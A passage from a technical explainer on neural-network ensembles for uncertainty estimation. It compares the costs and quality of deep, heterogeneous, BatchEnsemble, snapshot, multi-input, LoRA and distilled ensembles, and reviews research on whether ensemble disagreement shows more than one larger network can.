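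The experiments used pairs drawn from seven small open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own predictions. It did better than entropy on 12 of 15 pairs. Having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two matched worked slightly better than the score on MMLU and much better on mathematics problems, but took more computation.

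The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so part of the signal could come from a better model detecting a worse one's mistakes. On MMLU, though, the score did not work better when the accuracy gap was larger, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. On TriviaQA, a larger gap helped, probably because the second model can detect an error only if it has learned the fact. In one TriviaQA pair with almost equal accuracy, the second model's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share, and recommend relying on the first model's own uncertainty in those cases.

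## What each kind of ensemble costs, and how the cost can be cut

An ensemble requires training every member, storing its weights and running it on each input. Deep and heterogeneous ensembles need the same compute and storage for this if their members are equally large. The main difference is that deep ensembles usually take less work to tune and code, because their members share a design. Several methods reduce compute or storage by letting members share weights or a training run, but the members may then disagree too little to be useful.

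### Training, memory and prediction time

An ensemble of $M$ equally large members needs $M$ training runs, $M$ sets of weights and $M$ predictions per input. Five language models with 7 billion weights each, at two bytes per weight, take up 70 GB, compared with 14 GB for one. Memory matters much less for small image classifiers. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so four take up about 180 MB at four bytes per weight.

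The members don't depend on one another, so an engineer can train them and run them either in parallel on several machines or one after another on a single machine. Running five members in parallel takes only as long as running the slowest one, but the total computation is still five times that of one member. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, give the example of a classifier at a sorting station that has to predict fast enough to keep up with the conveyor belt.

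Members with the same architecture take the same time to run. If each takes 10 milliseconds, five take 10 milliseconds in parallel and 50 one after another. Replacing one of them with a network that takes 50 milliseconds raises these times to 50 and 90. Members with the same architecture can also run as a single computation, in which the software stacks their weight matrices for each layer and applies them all at once. This makes better use of a graphics card that one small network would leave mostly idle. Matrices of different shapes can't be stacked this way.

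A mixed ensemble can save memory by including smaller models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a model less than half the size of a 7-billion-parameter model still helped detect the larger model's errors. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model together take up 20 GB, while two 7-billion-parameter models take up 28 GB.

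### Tuning and engineering

Before training a network for real use, engineers usually try out different learning rates, strengths of weight decay and other settings. Suppose they spend 20 training runs on tuning each design. For a deep ensemble of five, they tune once and then train five members with the chosen settings, for a total of 20 + 5 = 25 runs. If each member has its own design, they tune all five designs and then train the five members, for a total of 5 × 20 + 5 = 105 runs. With $T$ tuning runs per design and $M$ members, the totals are $T + M$ and $M(T+1)$. If engineers can copy good settings for every design from published work, both ensembles take only five runs.

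Thuy and Benoit tuned a small image classifier with 20 runs and reused its settings for all eight members of a deep ensemble, for a total of 28 runs. Tuning eight designs separately would have taken 168. However, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the best settings for one network may not be the best for an ensemble.

Thuy and Benoit think deep ensembles require less computation than mixtures of architectures and are easier to implement, although they did not build such a mixture for comparison. Engineers also combine neural networks with other kinds of model, such as boosted decision trees. Thuy and Benoit say these combinations require less computation than a deep ensemble but are harder to implement, because engineers have to develop several models instead of one.

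For a deep ensemble, engineers write one training program, run it with a new seed for each member, and rerun it when new data arrive. A mixed ensemble may need several programs, each with its own way of preparing the inputs, and a software update can break any of them. Its members may also need separate calibration, as the image models of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did.

Language models from different developers often divide text into tokens differently, so engineers cannot simply average the models' next-token probabilities. They have to compare whole answers instead, which requires a way to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

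Sharing one program also carries a risk, because a bug in how it prepares the data affects every member alike.

### When a mixed ensemble is cheap to train

The figure of 105 runs assumes that engineers tune every design separately and then discard the networks they trained during tuning. They can save most of that compute by putting those networks in the ensemble. The table compares several ways to build an ensemble of five, again with 20 tuning runs per design.

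| Ensemble | Tuning runs | Further training runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five public models, already trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five networks left over from tuning one design | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | 20 | up to 25 | up to 45 |
| Five separately tuned designs | 100 | 5 | 105 |

The five leftover networks form a heterogeneous ensemble because their settings differ, and they take fewer runs than a deep ensemble. But this works only if each network was fully trained during tuning. Engineers often stop unpromising runs early or tune on a small part of the data, which leaves few usable networks.

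The hyper-deep ensembles of Wenzel and colleagues retrain networks with different seeds after a random search, which takes up to $K^2$ additional runs for an ensemble of $K$ members. Their larger experiments used a search of 100 runs and four members, for a total of at most 116 runs. A deep ensemble that retrains the best setting from the same search four times takes 104. The gap widens for larger ensembles, and ten members would take up to 200 runs instead of 110.

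Searching for architectures takes far more computing time than using a published one. Zaidi and colleagues trained 400 networks for each CIFAR dataset, which took about 40 minutes per network on one graphics card, or 267 hours per dataset. Their 200 networks for Tiny ImageNet took about 3 hours each, or 600 hours in total. A deep ensemble of ten networks with a published architecture would have taken about 7 hours on each CIFAR dataset and 30 on Tiny ImageNet.

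However, someone who wants a deep ensemble with an equally good architecture has to run a search too. Zaidi and colleagues' random search for one architecture trained as many networks as their search for a mixed ensemble, and building the deep ensemble then took ten more training runs. The mixed ensemble needed no further training because its members came directly from the search. So mixing architectures takes much more computation than building a deep ensemble from a known architecture, but slightly less than searching for a new architecture first.

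One pool of trained networks can also supply several ensembles. Zaidi and colleagues selected a separate ensemble for each level of image distortion without training any more networks. Another of their experiments needed negligible computing because it drew on 1,000 networks that other researchers had already trained and published. Evolutionary search reached the same loss as random selection about 6.6 times faster there, a speedup that would matter more if the networks still had to be trained.

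Long searches can finish sooner if they run in parallel. Zaidi and colleagues spread the evolutionary search over 20 machines, and the networks in a random pool can all train at the same time. Running in parallel does not reduce the memory or computation needed to use the ensemble, which still has ten sets of weights and makes ten predictions per input.

### What members can share

The other way to reduce the resources needed is to make the members less separate. The table lists the main methods and approximately what each needs for $M$ members, as a multiple of what an ordinary network needs.

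| Method | What the members share | Training | Stored weights | Runs through the network per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Nothing but the recipe | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
| BatchEnsemble | Almost all weights | 1 to $M$ | About 1 | $M$, done together |
| Snapshots | One training run | 1 | $M$ | $M$ |
| Multi-input network | One network that takes $M$ inputs | Slightly over 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
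| Several output heads | All layers but the last | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Low-rank adapters | A pretrained network | $M$ fine-tuning runs | Slightly over 1 | $M$ |
| Distillation | One network imitates them all | $M + 1$ | 1 | 1 |

Gillis and Trappenberg observe that ensembles generally need more computing resources as their members become more separate and share less of the network. They find the strongest uncertainty estimates only in the most resource-intensive ensembles, because only those ensembles have members that reach truly different solutions. They also give top ratings for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to some methods that use a single network and little computation. These methods measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data.

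### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) introduced BatchEnsemble, in which all members share one large weight matrix per layer and each has two short vectors of its own. Member $i$ uses the weights

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

where $W$ is the shared matrix, $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the member's vectors, and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is therefore the shared weight multiplied by the $a$-th number in $r_i$ and the $b$-th number in $s_i$. For example,

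$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad r_i=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad s_i=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{give}\quad W_i=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\-3&-8\end{pmatrix}.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds 2,000. Four members have 1.008 million weights in total, compared with 4 million for four separate matrices.

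The computer never has to write out the members' matrices, because

$$W_i x = r_i \circ \big(W(s_i \circ x)\big).$$

For each member $i$, BatchEnsemble scales the inputs by a vector $s_i$, multiplies them by a weight matrix that all members share, and scales the results by a second vector $r_i$. It can process all $M$ members together by copying each input $M$ times and applying a different member's vectors to each copy. Wen and colleagues report that a four-member BatchEnsemble ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble and used a third of the memory.

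This method saves memory but hardly any arithmetic, because the scaled inputs differ between members and the computer still has to multiply each one by the large matrix. It saves time only when the device can process the scaled inputs in parallel, using capacity that a single one would leave idle.

During training, one can either split each batch of examples among the $M$ members, so that with four members each sees a quarter of it, or give every member the whole batch. Splitting takes $M$ times less computation, but each member learns from fewer examples in every pass through the data.

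### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles*, the first version of their study, Thuy and Benoit (2024) reported that BatchEnsemble was better than a deep ensemble and trained seven times as fast. In the revised version, they reported only that it matched the deep ensemble. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network and took nearly as long to train as a deep ensemble.

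In the table, results separated by slashes are for one network, the deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble.

| | Thuy and Benoit, first version | Thuy and Benoit, revised | Zamyatin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Five industrial parts | Five industrial parts | CIFAR-10 |
| Weights in one network | 81,000 | 81,000 | 11.2 million |
| Members | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Passes through the data | 200 / 200 / 250 | 200 / 200 / 300 | 75 / 75 / 75 |
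| Learning rate | 0.001 for all | Tuned | 0.05 for all |
| Starting values of the vectors | Random signs | Random signs | Random values around 1 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% / 98.1% / 98.8% | 97.7% / 98.5% / 98.7% | 94.1% / 95.2% / 93.8% |
| NLL | 0.112 / 0.070 / 0.050 | 0.105 / 0.044 / 0.050 | 0.237 / 0.152 / 0.230 |
| Relative training time | 1 / 10 / 1.5 | 1 / 8 / 1.85 | 1 / 5 / 4.1 |

Tuning probably explains much of the change between the two versions of the industrial study. With 20 tuning runs, Thuy and Benoit found a learning rate of 0.0076 for the single network and 0.0021 for BatchEnsemble with eight members. The original rate of 0.001 was about half the tuned rate for BatchEnsemble but about an eighth of the tuned rate for the deep ensemble's members. After tuning, the deep ensemble's NLL fell from 0.070 to 0.044, while BatchEnsemble's stayed at 0.050. The data split and the ensemble size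 also changed, so the comparison is not exact.

BatchEnsemble still led in one test in the revised study. Thuy and Benoit mixed in images of ten unfamiliar parts and let the ensembles abstain when their total uncertainty exceeded a threshold. At every threshold, BatchEnsemble was more accurate on the remaining images. Part of this lead may come from abstaining more often, which can raise accuracy on the images that remain, because BatchEnsemble was typically slightly more uncertain about the unfamiliar parts than the deep ensemble was. Comparing the methods at equal rates of abstention would have been fairer.

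BatchEnsemble's speed advantage also shrank, because it now trained for 50% longer than the other networks. In the revised study, it took 1.85 times as long as a single network, so it trained about 4.3 times as fast as the deep ensemble. With tuning included, the deep ensemble took less time. Twenty tuning runs and one final run of BatchEnsemble took as long as about 39 runs of the single network, compared with 28 for the deep ensemble, assuming every tuning run went to full length. BatchEnsemble saves time overall only from the third time engineers train it with the same settings.

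The difference in training time from the 2026 study is probably due to how fully each network used the graphics card. Both groups gave every member all the data and used the same model of card. One copy of Thuy and Benoit's tiny network would leave most of the card idle, so adding copies slowed each pass through the data by only about 20%. A ResNet-18 needs far more computation per image. Zamyatin and colleagues took 61 minutes to train four members together, compared with 15 for one network and 75 for a deep ensemble. Thuy and Benoit trained their deep ensemble's members separately, and combining these small networks into one computation would probably have made that much faster too.

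### Why the members failed to disagree

The difference in quality matters more for epistemic uncertainty. Zamyatin and colleagues used mutual information to measure disagreement on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. Disagreement averaged 0.277 in the deep ensemble and 0.122 with Monte Carlo dropout, but only 0.010 in BatchEnsemble. On heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.176 in the deep ensemble and 0.008 in BatchEnsemble.

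In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the members of a BatchEnsemble had weights with a cosine similarity close to 1 and almost never made different predictions, even on distorted digits or pictures of clothing. The members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in weights and predictions.

The starting values of the members' vectors may be part of the reason. Thuy and Benoit started each entry at +1 or −1 at random, whereas Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. For a large layer, the cosine similarity between two members at the start is approximately

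$$\cos(W_i,W_j)\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_ir_j]\;\mathbb{E}[s_is_j]}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]\;\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

where each letter stands for a single randomly drawn entry. With random signs, the average products in the numerator are zero, so the members start at right angles, like those of a deep ensemble. With the normal distribution, the similarity is 1/(1.25 × 1.25) = 0.64. The members in the 2026 study therefore started out much alike, and on the digits they ended up even more so. Thuy and Benoit also cite Wen and colleagues' observation that random signs often make the members more diverse.

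Zamyatin and colleagues instead attribute most of the difference from Wen and colleagues' good results to scale. Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Results from Wenzel and colleagues give this explanation some support. BatchEnsemble did slightly worse than a single network when they used the small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (an NLL of 0.278 versus 0.262), but with the much larger Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, it reached an NLL of about 0.69, achieving roughly four-fifths of the deep ensemble's improvement over a single network.

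Network size alone cannot explain this, since Thuy and Benoit's network was more than a hundred times smaller than a ResNet-18. The explanation may be how much capacity a network has left after learning its task. Telling five industrial parts apart in computer-generated images is easy, so even a small network may have room for several solutions. Thuy and Benoit also trained BatchEnsemble for four times as many passes as Zamyatin and colleagues did. None of these studies varied the starting values, training length and network size one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

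An ensemble can also gain little because its members are individually weak, even if they disagree. In Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment, the ratio of disagreement to error rate was more than half as high for BatchEnsemble's members as for the deep ensemble's, but BatchEnsemble was no better than one network. Its members were probably weaker, because each had to use weights that also suited the others.

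Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weights available to BatchEnsemble are a vanishingly small part of those available to a deep ensemble. This doesn't by itself limit disagreement, because random signs already make members perpendicular within that small part. When they gave members more freedom by varying individual entries in image filters instead of scaling whole channels, disagreement on house numbers rose from 0.010 to 0.043, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% to 93.1%.

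Anyone using BatchEnsemble for epistemic uncertainty should measure how much its members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Good accuracy is not enough, because a single well-trained network can have it too. For this reason, Zamyatin and colleagues recommend reporting disagreement alongside the usual tests.

### Shared weights with different settings

Wenzel and colleagues extended BatchEnsemble into the hyper-batch ensemble, a heterogeneous ensemble that needs less compute and memory than a set of separate networks. Its members share most of their weights but differ in settings such as the strength of weight decay. Each layer receives these settings as an additional input and learns how to adjust its weights to them.

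Training alternates between two steps. In the first, each member draws settings at random from its own range, and the shared network learns from the training data. In the second, the method adjusts the ranges to lower the loss on validation data, with a bonus that keeps them from becoming too narrow. The members can end up with different settings without a separate tuning run for each.

A hyper-batch ensemble has about twice as many weights as BatchEnsemble and takes about twice as long to train. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the NLL by about 7% with ResNet-20 and 2% with Wide ResNet-28-10. The Wide ResNet ensemble reached 82.0% accuracy because its members complemented one another, although individually they averaged only 78.8%, less than the 80.1% of a separately trained single network.

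### Snapshots from one training run

A snapshot ensemble, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, saves the same network at several moments of one training run. To make the snapshots differ, the method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate:

1. Start with a high learning rate and lower it gradually until the network settles into a solution.
2. Save the weights as one member.
3. Raise the learning rate again, which pushes the network away from that solution.
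4. Repeat until the planned training time runs out.

Training a snapshot ensemble of $M$ networks takes no longer than training one network, but the ensemble still needs $M$ sets of weights and $M$ predictions per input. The snapshots also share the training time. In 200 passes through the data, eight snapshots get 25 passes each, and the early ones are often inaccurate. Later snapshots are more accurate but more alike, because each starts from the previous one's weights.

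In the revised industrial study, eight snapshots reached 97.2% accuracy, slightly below the 97.7% of one ordinary network. Their total uncertainty rose on unfamiliar parts, but mostly because each snapshot was less certain, not because the snapshots disagreed. Fort and colleagues also found that snapshots from one run disagree much less than separate runs, although they did not raise the learning rate between snapshots. Snapshots may be more useful when a network can reach a good solution in a fraction of the available training time.

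### Several members inside one network

Researchers can often remove 70% to 80% of a trained network's connections without making it less accurate. A multi-input network, often called MIMO, uses this spare capacity to hold several ensemble members. Havasi and colleagues introduced it in 2020.

For three members, the network takes three images and has three outputs. During training, the images are unrelated, and each output must classify its own image. The other two images don't help with this, so the network learns three largely separate paths through the same layers. To make a prediction, the network is given the same image three times, and the three outputs are averaged. Only the first and last layers need to be larger, so this method saves arithmetic as well as memory.

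The members compete for the network's capacity, and Havasi and colleagues found that three or four members usually work best. Sometimes showing the same image to several members during training can ease this competition by letting them share features, but it also makes them more alike. With three members, Thuy and Benoit's multi-input network took 1.5 times as long to train as a single ordinary network and about 1.15 times as long to make predictions. Its accuracy was 96.6%, about one percentage point lower than the ordinary network's, perhaps because such a small network had little capacity to spare.

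Packed ensembles reserve a separate part of the network for each member. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Splitting it into four unconnected blocks leaves 250 × 250 = 62,500 weights in each, or 250,000 in total. Doubling the width of each block brings the total back to a million, with 500 × 500 weights per member. The members have the same architecture, so they run as one computation, but each is smaller than the original network.

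Sharing every layer except the last saves even more computation and memory. A ResNet-18's last layer for ten classes has only about 5,000 of its 11 million weights, so five such output heads add almost nothing to the network's size. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared methods for devices with little computing power, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and found that an ensemble of heads was the fastest. Klein trained the heads with an added term that pushes their predictions apart, because heads that share layers can easily become alike.

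Such heads can differ only in how they use the shared layers' features. If these layers don't capture the feature that makes an image unfamiliar, no head can use it. In a deep ensemble, each member can learn different features.

### Low-rank adapters for large models

For a large pretrained model, engineers can store one copy of the model and a small set of changes for each member. LoRA, the form of fine-tuning mentioned earlier, leaves the pretrained weights $W$ fixed and gives member $i$ the weights

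$$W_i = W + B_iA_i .$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, $B_i$ might be 1,000 by 8 and $A_i$ 8 by 1,000. Each member adds 16,000 weights, so four members have 1.064 million weights in total instead of 4 million. If each member adds 20 million weights to a model with 7 billion, five members take up about 14.2 GB instead of 70 GB.

Each member still needs its own fine-tuning run and its own prediction, so the method mainly saves memory. Fine-tuning also takes less memory, because it updates only the small matrices.

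$B_i$ usually starts at zero, so every member begins as the same pretrained model. The members can differ only through what they learn in fine-tuning, and they keep any pretraining errors that fine-tuning doesn't correct. Eisenstein and colleagues found this limitation in reward models that shared their pretraining. Varying the sizes and dropout rates of the additions may help, as it did for the text classifier in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*.

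### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation starts with a trained ensemble and trains one new network, the student, to imitate it. Training takes $M + 1$ runs, but afterwards engineers need to store and run only the student. The extra training run is worthwhile if the student makes very many predictions.

The simplest student learns only the ensemble's average probabilities, so it would learn the same probabilities from all three ensembles in the first section's table. It could still be more accurate than an ordinary network, but it could not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

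To preserve that distinction, the student can learn how the members' predictions are spread. With two classes, it can output two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, that describe a beta distribution over the probability of class one. The mean and variance of that distribution are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)} .$$

If five members give class one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.128, which corresponds to a beta distribution with $a=b=0.48$. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 have the same mean but a variance of 0.008, which corresponds to $a=b=15.1$. A single prediction from the student can therefore show whether the members disagree strongly or weakly.

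The student also needs training inputs on which the ensemble members disagree. The members have all fitted the original training data, so they mostly agree there, and a student trained only on those inputs learns little about where they disagree. Engineers can add other kinds of unlabelled inputs, because the student learns from the ensemble's predictions instead of labels. On inputs unlike any it was trained on, the student has to extrapolate how much the members would disagree, and it may be confidently wrong.

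Distillation needs only the members' predictions, so it also works for mixed ensembles. Engineers can combine networks with different architectures during training and then deploy one student with a single codebase and a constant run time. They still have to train all the members, and keep them or their training programs to distil a new student when the data change.

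## Whether an ensemble tells more than one larger network

The computing power used to train an ensemble could instead train one larger network, which might predict just as well. The ensemble would still differ in showing disagreement among its members, because a single network gives only one set of probabilities. In 2022, Abe and colleagues tested whether this disagreement explains why ensembles handle unfamiliar data better than their individual members do. They concluded that a suitable larger network can reproduce the benefits, and reported that they had not yet found any reason beyond practical ones to prefer a deep ensemble.

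### Disagreement at equal member uncertainty

Researchers had thought that variance among members makes ensembles more cautious on unfamiliar data, where the shared training data constrain the members less. To check this, Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each using a different architecture. They compared ordinary test images with shifted images of the same classes. Some shifted images came from newly collected versions of the test sets, some came from another collection of photographs, and some were digitally distorted.

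The variance was higher on the shifted images, as expected. But when the researchers compared only images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the difference nearly disappeared. It was about 1% in their two main examples, and a few per cent or not statistically significant in most other cases. In a few ensembles, the members disagreed clearly more on particular distortions, but there was no consistent pattern.

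In the ensembles tested, the members' average uncertainty largely determined the expected variance, and knowing whether an image was shifted added almost no information. This relationship is not mathematically necessary. Five members whose probabilities for class one are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 have an average uncertainty of 0.244 and a variance of 0.256. Five members that all give it 0.858 have the same average uncertainty but no variance.

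This is a problem for anyone who treats the members' average uncertainty as noise in the data and the variance between members as epistemic uncertainty. If two images are equally ambiguous but only one resembles the training data, the members should disagree more about the one that doesn't. Abe and colleagues show this behavior in exact Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process trained on 25 points between 0 and 5. The noise variance at input $x$ was $\sin^2 x + 0.01$, which is the same at 2 and −2, although only 2 is within the training range. At equal noise, the posterior variance was much higher for inputs below zero. They therefore advise against treating ensemble members as true samples from a posterior.

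The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensembles, because the Gaussian process was given the true noise at every input. A network's probabilities mix noise with epistemic uncertainty, and its confidence often falls on unfamiliar images. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the members' average entropy includes any epistemic uncertainty they all share. Comparing images with equal average uncertainty may therefore remove part of the effect the test was meant to detect.

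The inputs also differed in how unfamiliar they were. The Gaussian process had no training data below zero, whereas the shifted images showed classes the networks had learned. The test did not include images from outside those classes, such as the house numbers on which Fort and colleagues' networks disagreed strongly. Its results are good evidence that ensembles do not cleanly separate noise from ignorance, but weaker evidence that their disagreement is unrelated to ignorance.

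### Where a wider network improves

The variance among an ensemble's members equals the ensemble's gain in Brier score, so Abe and colleagues examined whether a larger network improves on the same images as the ensemble does. They compared four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth.

| | Four ResNet-18 networks | One WideResNet-18-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
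| Accuracy, newly collected test set | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, newly collected test set | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The ensemble's improvement in Brier score over a single ResNet-18 on each image correlated with the wide network's improvement on the same image, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set.

Part of this correlation is automatic because both improvements are measured against the same network's score. If that network does badly on an image by chance, almost any other model will improve on it. Even three unrelated scores with equal variance would produce a correlation of 0.5. The control comparisons are therefore more informative. The ensemble's improvements resembled the wide network's about as closely as one would expect for two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks, with no statistically significant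 difference.

Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement among an ensemble's members estimates how much a larger model would improve a prediction. Someone who uses disagreement to decide which data to collect might therefore need a bigger network instead. But error that a better model would remove is also epistemic, so disagreement can still measure part of epistemic uncertainty. The wide network matches the ensemble's predictions, but its single set of probabilities doesn't directly show which predictions a still larger network would change.

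The test matched the two models on performance but not on size. If every layer of the WideResNet is four times as wide, as its name suggests, it has about sixteen times as many weights as one ResNet-18 and four times as many as the ensemble. The result doesn't show whether an ensemble or a single network is better when both have the same number of weights.

### Accuracy under dataset shift

Among single networks, a plot of accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary images is often close to a line. Taori and colleagues call a model effectively robust if it does better on shifted images than the line predicts. Suppose that networks with 92% ordinary accuracy typically reach 66% on shifted images, and networks with 94% reach 70%. If an ensemble raises ordinary accuracy from 92% to 94% and shifted accuracy from 66% to 70%, it does no better on shifted images than a typical single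 network with 94% ordinary accuracy. It would have to exceed 70% to be effectively robust.

Abe and colleagues used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks, with 32 architectures, and 78 existing ImageNet networks, and trained more of their own. They fitted separate trends for single networks and deep ensembles, relating performance on ordinary images to performance on shifted ones, and the two trends were nearly identical. They found the same for NLL, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. They couldn't apply the test to ECE, because a network's ECE on ordinary images hardly predicted its ECE on shifted ones.

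Each heterogeneous ensemble combined four existing networks, drawn at random from a group with similar ordinary accuracy. The members could differ in architecture and training procedure. These ensembles also followed the line, as did Monte Carlo dropout and multi-input networks.

Zaidi and colleagues, by contrast, found that ensembles of different architectures had a clear advantage on heavily distorted images. The two results need not conflict, because Zaidi and colleagues used distorted validation images to select networks that worked well together, whereas a random draw uses no information about the shift. Abe and colleagues also report that single networks can depart from the line under heavy distortion, so a search can find networks that withstand distortion better than their ordinary accuracy suggests.

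The studies also used different baselines. Zaidi and colleagues compared their ensembles with deep ensembles, so their results don't show whether one larger network, chosen using the same distorted images, would have done as well. So mixing architectures at random may give no extra robustness, even though selecting them for a known kind of shift does.

The experiments with heterogeneous ensembles tested only the ensembles' averaged predictions. Abe and colleagues compared disagreement at equal member uncertainty only for deep ensembles, so their study doesn't show whether members with different architectures disagree more on shifted images even when their individual uncertainty is the same.

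### Several networks on one budget

Despite their criticism, Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve a neural network on both familiar and shifted data. They say a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy to train, and suggest that the choice between them may depend on which performs better with a given number of weights or amount of computation.

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, compared one WideResNet-28-10 with an ensemble of sixteen thinner networks that had the same total number of weights. The single network reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the ensemble 82.5%. Each thinner network had a sixteenth of the weights but was still about a quarter as wide, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width.

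Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues extended the comparison to many widths and two types of network in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020). They tuned weight decay and dropout for each size and calibrated the predictions before comparing them. An ensemble of medium-sized networks often beat one wide network with the same total number of weights, even when that total was smaller than a standard network's. The ensembles were only moderately slower to train and run.

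Their analysis of NLL explains why the best division lies between one huge network and many tiny ones. For one image, let $\mu$ be the average probability that networks with different seeds give to the true class, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that probability. For a large enough number of members $n$, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathrm{NLL}_n \approx -\ln\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 n}.$$

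With $\mu = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the first term is 0.357. The second is 0.010 for four members and 0.003 for sixteen. Adding members reduces only the second term, while making each member smaller tends to lower $\mu$ and so raise the first. The measured losses followed a similar curve closely enough for Lobacheva and colleagues to predict the best division, or one close to it, from six trained networks of each size.

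They also found that the largest networks gained less from ensembling, and suspected these networks needed more careful regularization. If so, better tuning might have improved the single wide network and reduced the ensemble's lead.

The graph ensembles of Vieira and colleagues improved little on a single member, so a larger network would need only a small improvement to match them, and their calibration was sometimes worse than a single member's. On one regression dataset, averaging five networks lowered the NLL from 0.87 to 0.75 but raised the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.27.

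### Theory for models with random features

Random-feature models allow a more exact mathematical comparison between one large model and several small ones. A random-feature model resembles a network with one hidden layer whose units keep their random starting weights. Training fits only the output weights, usually with a ridge penalty, which works like weight decay. A model with more features than training examples is overparameterized and can fit the training data exactly.

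Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, write the expected error of $K$ such models as

$$E_K = B^2 + \frac{V}{K},$$

where $B^2$ is the squared bias plus the noise and $V$ is the variance due to the random features. They prove that if $K$ models share a fixed number of features, the lowest error comes from $K=1$, provided that one tunes the ridge penalty. If the penalty keeps the bias constant, the variance falls faster when one enlarges a model than when one adds more models.

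Splitting one large network into an ensemble worsens performance only slightly as long as each member remains strongly overparameterized. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, ensembles also stayed close to their best performance over a wider range of regularization penalties than single large networks did. A practitioner who can't tune a large model well might therefore do better with an ensemble. Ruben and colleagues attribute the exceptions to their rule among deep networks to feature learning, in which hidden layers adapt to the task, as they do not in random-feature models. They also suggest that overfitting from poor regularization may explain some exceptions.

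*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies models with little or no ridge penalty and makes weaker assumptions about the features. It proves that, without a penalty, an infinite ensemble of overparameterized models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a small penalty, the difference between their predictions grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

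A similar argument applies when the total number of features is finite. An ensemble of $M$ models with $D$ features each has the same expected prediction as one model with $MD$ features. Both have roughly $1/M$ of the variance of one $D$-feature model, so their errors should be similar. Small neural networks trained on California house prices showed much the same pattern.

The theory also gives disagreement a precise meaning. Let $h_D(x)$ be the prediction of a model with $D$ features and $h_\infty(x)$ that of the infinitely wide model. Since $h_\infty$ is also the average over all models of width $D$,

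$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h_D(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

The ensemble's disagreement therefore measures how much a prediction would change if the model became infinitely wide, which fits what Abe and colleagues found about larger networks. The infinitely wide model can still be wrong where data are scarce, and disagreement doesn't measure that error.

If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance simplifies to

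$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h_D(x)\big) = \frac{r^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model's function, and $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. Disagreement then ranks inputs exactly as that Gaussian process would, but its size depends on the width. With 100 training examples, increasing the number of features from 1,101 to 10,101 divides the disagreement by ten, although nobody has collected any more data.

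With ReLU features, which are closer to those of real networks, even the ranking can differ from the Gaussian process's. Dern and colleagues conclude that disagreement in overparameterized ensembles generally has no standard Bayesian or frequentist interpretation. Their proof doesn't cover networks that learn their features, and experiments show that language models can behave differently.

### Language models with limited data

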